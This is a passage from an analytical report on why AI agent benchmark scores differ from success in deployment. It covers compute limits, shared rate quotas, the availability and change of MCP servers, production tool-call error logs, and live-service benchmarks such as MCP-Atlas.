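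Raising memory beyond three times the recommended amount reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the extra memory allowed solutions that couldn't run before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many standard software packages. With a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and succeed under the same limit.

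A benchmark score can therefore understate an agent's success in real use if the agent's owner runs it on a larger machine than the benchmark provides. This is consistent with the idea of an execution shortfall, because a score from a machine with too few resources already includes the effects of friction.

Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Eight of them had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably, and nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Most of the tested agents scored higher after the corrections, by up to 12.1 percent. Some of the gain came from rewriting unclear or mistaken instructions, so it doesn't measure the effect of resources alone. Version 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to choose resource limits that don't affect the score.

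The effect of resources is smaller on other benchmarks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs of each, five times as much memory raised Anthropic's score by 1.54 points. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the compared agents had the same resources.

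Infrastructure problems can also affect which tasks are scored. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70 percent of the 477 might have solved anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent of the full set, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it would have solved.

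### Load from the operator's own agents

Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy periods slow down the connection to the model, but they didn't measure the effect. There is even less evidence about the load that an operator's own agents create, although anyone who goes from testing one agent to running a service with hundreds will have to deal with it.

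In the earlier example, 20 agents send 200 searches a minute against a shared quota of 100. If the harness tries each search up to three times and half of all attempts still fail, 12.5 percent of searches fail all three times, and 93 percent of tasks with 20 searches lose at least one. But retries add to the load, so more than half of the attempts will fail. Waiting longer between attempts wastes fewer requests, but can't raise the number of successful searches above 100 a minute. If the agents take turns to stay within the quota, each can make only five searches a minute, so they face delays instead of failed searches.

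Fault injection usually doesn't make failures more likely as agents send more requests, and neither Rabanser's wrapper nor Gupta's did. CooperBench and CoAgent ran agents in parallel, but they studied conflicts between the agents' work rather than a shared quota.

A simple, direct test would run the same tasks with 1, 5 and 20 copies of an agent against a simulated service with a fixed quota, and record the success rate and the time per task. A second run with a larger quota would show how much of any decline in success came from the quota and how much from the agents changing each other's data.

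## Observations of live tools and deployed agents

Fault injection can't show how often agents run into failures in real use. Researchers and companies have tried to find out by scanning public tool servers, logging the calls of deployed agents and running benchmarks on live services. Many public servers don't work at all, but the tools that businesses choose to connect are probably much more reliable.

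### A random draw from the registry

About 31 percent of the official MCP registry consists of packages that users install and run on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 of these servers at random. A program tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying a password.

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the opening exchange | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to complete it | 150 | 37.5% |
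| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Each server got only one attempt, so a temporary glitch counted as a failure, and the share that could ever start is somewhat higher. The 53 servers that needed credentials may work for someone with an account. Afsar also tried 24 popular or officially maintained servers, and 16 started. That suggests well-known servers start more often, though 24 is too few to measure the difference precisely.

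The working servers listed 2,766 tools, and none had a serious formatting error in its description. MCP lets developers mark whether a tool only reads data and whether a call is safe to repeat, but 58.8 percent of the tools had no such marks. If a call to one of them times out, the description doesn't show the harness whether a retry might repeat an action such as buying a ticket.

When two tool descriptions on real servers were near-duplicates, both always came from the same server, whereas nearly all of BFCL's near-duplicates came from separate tasks. For example, a real server might have one tool that lists a kind of record and another that fetches one. An agent connected to a real server may therefore have to choose between two similar tools, while an agent on BFCL mostly sees them one at a time. Real servers also offered 14 tools on average, compared with about two distinct tools per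 BFCL task. The comparison leaves out BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which store their tools separately.

### Servers that disappear

A server that is available today may be unavailable next month. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,869 remote servers, found through the hosting platform Smithery, once a week for three months. In the first week 72.7 percent were available, and by the twelfth only 52.0 percent were. The paper's introduction says that 20.7 percent of the servers were unavailable, but that figure is the drop in percentage points, and 48 percent were unavailable by the end.

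Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to incompatible updates because failing servers most often returned "bad request" and "internal server error". Those codes are weak evidence of the cause. A server its developer had abandoned could return the same errors, and a "bad request" reply shows that something was still running and had rejected the checker's message.

Turnover was much faster in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security scan that searched public sources such as code repositories and website certificates for MCP servers. Of the servers it found, 464 responded correctly on July 21, but 193 of those (41.6 percent) no longer did three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary previews of unfinished software, automated tests that start a server and then remove it, restarts on a hosting site, and developers' laptops going offline. Few businesses would have connected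 an agent to servers like these.

Servers that developers had listed in the official registry lasted longer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted the same 1,000 addresses on October 24 and November 24. They classed a server as unreachable if their requests ended in connection failures, timeouts or server errors. Of the 960 servers they could reach in October, 85 (about 9 percent) were unreachable a month later. One host accounted for 47 of those 85, and without it the figure would be about 4 percent. An agent that relied on several servers at that host would have lost them all at the same time.

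The same study found that version mismatches can cause persistent failures even when servers are running. A revision of MCP in July 2026 removed the opening exchange. In November, 400 of the 549 servers whose version Wang and colleagues could identify still responded only to the old method. A harness that used only the new method would have failed to connect to 73 percent of them, however often it tried. Operators can avoid these failures without changing the agent by using a harness that supports both methods.

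### Counting servers and counting calls

All these scans give an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a service with a million users, but an operator cares about the share of calls that fail. Suppose ten popular servers handle 99 percent of all calls and fail on 0.5 percent of them, while another 990 servers handle the remaining 1 percent and half of those servers are dead. A scan would find that almost half of all servers don't work, yet only about 1 percent of calls would fail. Even 1 percent is an overestimate, because people stop calling dead servers.

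A company also finds out that a server won't start when it first tries to connect to it, before any customer depends on the agent. A server that worked during set-up and later went down or changed is more dangerous. The repeated checks measure this better than a single sample does, but they still cover few of the tools that businesses depend on. In October, 292 of the 1,000 registry addresses required a login, which the researchers didn't have. A company's customer records or payment system would normally be behind such a login, or on a private network that no public scan can reach.

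### When a tool changes

The tools on a server may change even when the server stays online. Liu and colleagues traced the history of 515 published servers and found that, by the latest version, 32.5 percent of the original tools had changed and 22.1 percent were gone.

To test how such changes affect agents, they wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers, then had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code. Each round made one kind of change, such as adding a tool or rewording a description, and was meant to preserve what the tools could already do. They also tested agents on 86 tasks using real older versions of some servers. A language model scored how fully each agent completed its task on a scale of 1 to 10.

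| Model | Original tools | After five rewrites | Current real version | Older real version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that changes to tools disrupt agents' established workflows. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the agents read the current tool descriptions at the start of each run and so had no earlier workflow to disrupt. Agents also scored higher on the newer real versions of the tools than on the older ones, which is further evidence against the explanation.

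A simpler explanation for both results is that the researchers generated the tasks from the original servers and checked that agents could complete them there, so any other version, older or newer, was likely to suit the tasks less well. A version change might hurt a deployed agent more than it hurt these, because the operator may have written instructions around the old tools, but the experiment didn't test that.

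In one example, a harmless-looking change to a tool's description caused a silent failure. The tool searched for train tickets and accepted city names. Its new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked up one station in each city and searched only for trains between those two. No call failed, but the agent missed the trains from other stations, and its score fell from 10 to 5.

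### Failed calls in production

Bug reports can't supply a failure rate, because nobody counts the calls that worked. They surely undercount outages too, since someone whose hosting company has an outage has little reason to report a bug in the server's code. The 2026 study *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* sorted reported faults by type and found 63 in calling and running tools, 5 in simultaneous or repeated access to shared resources, and 1 in the underlying infrastructure.

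Logs from deployed systems do include the successful calls. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, draws on data from more than a thousand of its customers. It found that 5 percent of calls to language models returned an error in February 2026 and 2 percent in March. A Datadog press release (2026) gives the failure rate as around 5 percent, which matches the February rate but is more than double the March rate.

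Most of the improvement came from fewer "too many requests" errors. These fell from 3 percent of all calls in February (60 percent of errors) to about 0.6 percent in March (almost a third of errors). All other errors fell only from 2 percent of calls to about 1.4 percent. Datadog explains that teams within a company often share one quota, which bursts of activity can exhaust, and that retries then add to the load. This is some of the best evidence that contention affects deployed agents, but it concerns calls to the model, and tools could fail more or less often.

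Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* reports on calls made through a service the company sells, which connects agents to outside tools. The report covers 13 days in August 2026, 32 connected services and 133 kinds of action.

| Result | Calls | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Succeeded | 3,277 | 78.3% |
| Error while carrying out the action | 770 | 18.4% |
| User had too few credits | 56 | 1.3% |
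| User had not connected the service | 46 | 1.1% |
| User had not accepted a risk warning | 29 | 0.7% |
| Action not found | 9 | 0.2% |

The 770 errors in the second row are hard to interpret because, according to Aident AI, they can include network faults, invalid requests from the agent, refusals by the outside service, and cases where nobody knows whether the action went through. Only some of these are friction. The next three rows mostly reflect the state of the user's account, and the operator may want risky actions to stop until someone approves them.

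The log could also understate some problems because it leaves out calls that have no recorded outcome, which may include those that hung or lost their confirmation. The daily success rate ranged from 52.2 to 94.5 percent, with the worst rates on quiet days, so 13 days are too few to establish a typical rate even for this one service.

Successful calls took a median of 2.5 seconds, and 5 percent took longer than 18.4 seconds. If slow calls were independent, 64 percent of tasks with 20 calls would include at least one call over 18.4 seconds.

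### Failed calls and failed tasks

Aident states that it didn't measure whether users got what they wanted. At its success rate per call, an agent that never recovered from a failed call would complete only 38 percent of four-call tasks. Agents can recover from failed calls, so this figure is a poor forecast of how many tasks they complete.

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, the share of tool calls that failed ranged from 2.3 percent with GPT-5.4 to 12 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the agents worked in the same environment, so much of that difference probably came from the commands they wrote. Terminal commands failed 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for file operations. The agents recovered from most errors within the same run, so the share of calls that ruined a task was lower than the share that failed.

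*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage internal requests. It examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that unreliable tools did not drive the failures. Failed runs were more likely than successful ones to stop after very few calls or to continue past 30, sometimes in unproductive loops.

A failed call can also damage the result without anyone noticing. On its engineering blog, Datadog describes an agent that produced dashboards with several charts missing. The user saw no error, but a log of the run showed that calls to an internal data service had returned code 401, meaning the service had not accepted the agent's login. Retrying would not have helped, and the engineers fixed the problem by updating the credentials.

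### Benchmarks on live services

Live-service benchmarks measure task completion and tool friction together. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest, has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers. Most tasks combine information from at least two servers. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts, and the agent passes if it scores at least 75 percent.

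Twenty models passed between 40.2 and 82.2 percent of the tasks in May 2026, with Meta's Muse Spark scoring highest. Even if friction had caused all of Muse Spark's failures, it would have lowered the model's score by less than 18 points. The actual loss must be much smaller, because agents also fail on simulated tools that always work.

The paper classes 36.7 percent of failures as tool-related, but most of these were the agents' own mistakes:

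| Tool-related failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---:|
| Agent used no tool | 10.5% |
| Agent did not recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Agent chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Agent sent a malformed request | 6.9% |

Only the failures in the second row necessarily began with an error, and the agent may have caused some of those errors itself. Roughly 6,900 of the 20,000 runs failed, so unrecovered errors were the main cause of failure in about 3.6 percent of all runs. For Muse Spark the figure was about 2 percent. These estimates of the loss from visible failures are rough because a language model assigned the causes. They could also miss silent failures, because an agent that repeated a server's wrong answer might appear to have reasoned badly.

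The benchmark's design also removed some friction. Bandi and colleagues chose stable, well-documented servers, kept their software versions constant and restarted the servers between tasks. Human experts carried out every task before any model did. The tasks had to rely on information that would stay valid during the test, so an agent that read old data would often still be right. These choices make sense for comparing models, but they resemble ToolBench's removal of slow and broken interfaces.

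Labelling failures differently can attribute a much larger share of them to tools. Aident AI cites Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, which attributes 77.5 percent of failed runs to tool usage, including failed lookups and errors the agent didn't recover from. Neither that figure nor the 36.7 percent in MCP-Atlas measures the share of failures that would disappear if the tools worked perfectly.

An older live benchmark, *MCP-Universe* (2025), traced many of the agents' difficulties to long results and unfamiliar tools. A map service returned more detail than the agent could easily use, and a browser tool could return the code of an entire web page. Agents often sent a stock-price tool requests with the same start and end date, which it rejected. Connecting more servers with unrelated tools, for a total of 94 tools, cut Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map tasks from 22 to 11 percent.

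These problems would occur even on servers that never failed. A simulated benchmark with few tools and short results could miss them despite having no execution shortfall. The best model in that study, GPT-5, completed 43.7 percent of its tasks. Models have improved considerably since then, so the scores are out of date, but long results and crowded tool lists remain common.

### How deployed teams make the work easier

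Operators can reduce friction by giving agents work in which tool failures do less damage. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. If each step were one tool call that failed 2 percent of the time, with no recovery, shortening a task from 20 steps to five would raise its success rate from 67 to 90 percent.

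In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team also fixed the agent's workflow in advance. For example, one agent that prepared insurance approvals always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed the medical need, then identified risks, though it could decide how to carry out each stage. A fixed workflow reduces the number of unexpected tool calls, but the agent may be unable to work around a tool that fails.

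Some teams let agents read data but not change it. One such agent investigated faults in a company's systems and wrote reports for engineers, who made any repairs themselves. A read-only agent can usually repeat a failed search safely and cannot leave a booking half finished. Other teams tested the agent's changes in a separate environment before applying them. People checked the results of 74 percent of the surveyed agents, which gives them a chance to catch silent failures. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may still miss a wrong number from a tool.

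Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 case studies needed answers in real time. Those five included voice agents, for which delay was the main challenge. An 18-second tool call would therefore be harmless in many of these deployments but could easily make a caller hang up.

These precautions make it hard to infer a shortfall from production results. An agent's reported success rate may be 95 percent because the company gives it short tasks and passes the rest to employees. If friction made the longer tasks too risky to attempt, its effects include the work that the agent never does, which resembles the unfilled shares in a trading account.

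The interviews and survey also give a favourable picture of deployed agents, because Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through professional networks and studied systems that had reached production or a pilot. Teams that abandoned an agent because its tools kept failing would be missing from the sample. The data come from 2025, and teams may now allow longer runs because models have become more capable.

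### When a benchmark understates success

A benchmark's tools can be less reliable than those in a well-maintained deployment. A website may block a benchmark's browser as a bot but accept a company's agent through a paid account. If a login expires during the benchmark, every later task that needs it may fail until someone notices, while a business that depends on the same login has a strong reason to monitor and repair it. Someone who assumes the benchmark's tools worked without friction will then underestimate the deployed agent.

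MCP-Atlas stops an agent after 100 tool calls, and Bandi and colleagues say this limit caused a small number of failures, particularly in long tasks where the agent had to retry after real errors. They expect a higher limit to raise scores. They also warn that live services change their rate limits, logins and data formats without notice, which may make a few tasks impossible. A benchmark may keep scoring these tasks until its maintainers correct them, whereas the operator of a deployed agent would normally update its connection to the changed service.

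A model may also perform worse in a benchmark's harness than in the one a customer would use. In *MCP-Universe*, OpenAI's o3 completed 26.4 percent of tasks with ReAct and 31.6 percent with OpenAI's own agent software, a difference of 12 tasks out of 231. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 29.4 percent with ReAct and only 26.4 percent in Cursor, a commercial coding product. Cursor did especially badly on web searches, possibly because it used its own tools instead of those the benchmark supplied, so part of the drop could come from a mismatch between the product and the test.

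Software that analyses the runs can also report failures that didn't happen. *EmailBench* corrected an earlier claim that every attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to move a batch of emails had failed. Each response included a list of emails that the tool couldn't move, and the analysis had counted this list as an error even though it was empty. The harness also cut tool results off at 8,000 characters. The analysis allowed for this when counting failed calls, but the agent could still have missed information that a deployed harness would have shown it.

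These cases don't show that benchmarks understate success on average. But an evaluator needs to fix a broken login, a bug in the harness, or a machine with too little memory before treating the score as a result of frictionless tool execution.

### The same agent in both settings

Measuring the overstatement directly would require running the same agent on the same tasks in a benchmark and in production. None of MCP-Atlas, MCP-Universe, Datadog, Aident AI, or Pan and colleagues did this. MCP-Atlas and MCP-Universe report task scores on live services but no matching runs without friction. Datadog and Aident AI report failure rates for calls but no success rates for tasks. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on methods such as A/B tests, feedback and monitoring the agent in use.

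An operator could make the comparison with its own records. It would take a random sample of production tasks, including abandoned ones, and rebuild the data as it stood when each task began. It would then run the same version of the agent on simulated tools, with the same instructions, step limits and human approvals. The success rate in these simulated runs would be the frictionless score, which the operator could compare with the realised success rate in production. Running each simulated task several times would help separate the effect of friction from ordinary variation between runs.

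Judging whether production runs succeeded may be the hardest part. A coding team can run its tests within minutes, but an insurer may learn of its agent's mistake only after losing money or delaying a patient's approval. People may also have corrected the agent's work, and the operator would need to record those corrections to avoid counting an employee's success as the agent's.
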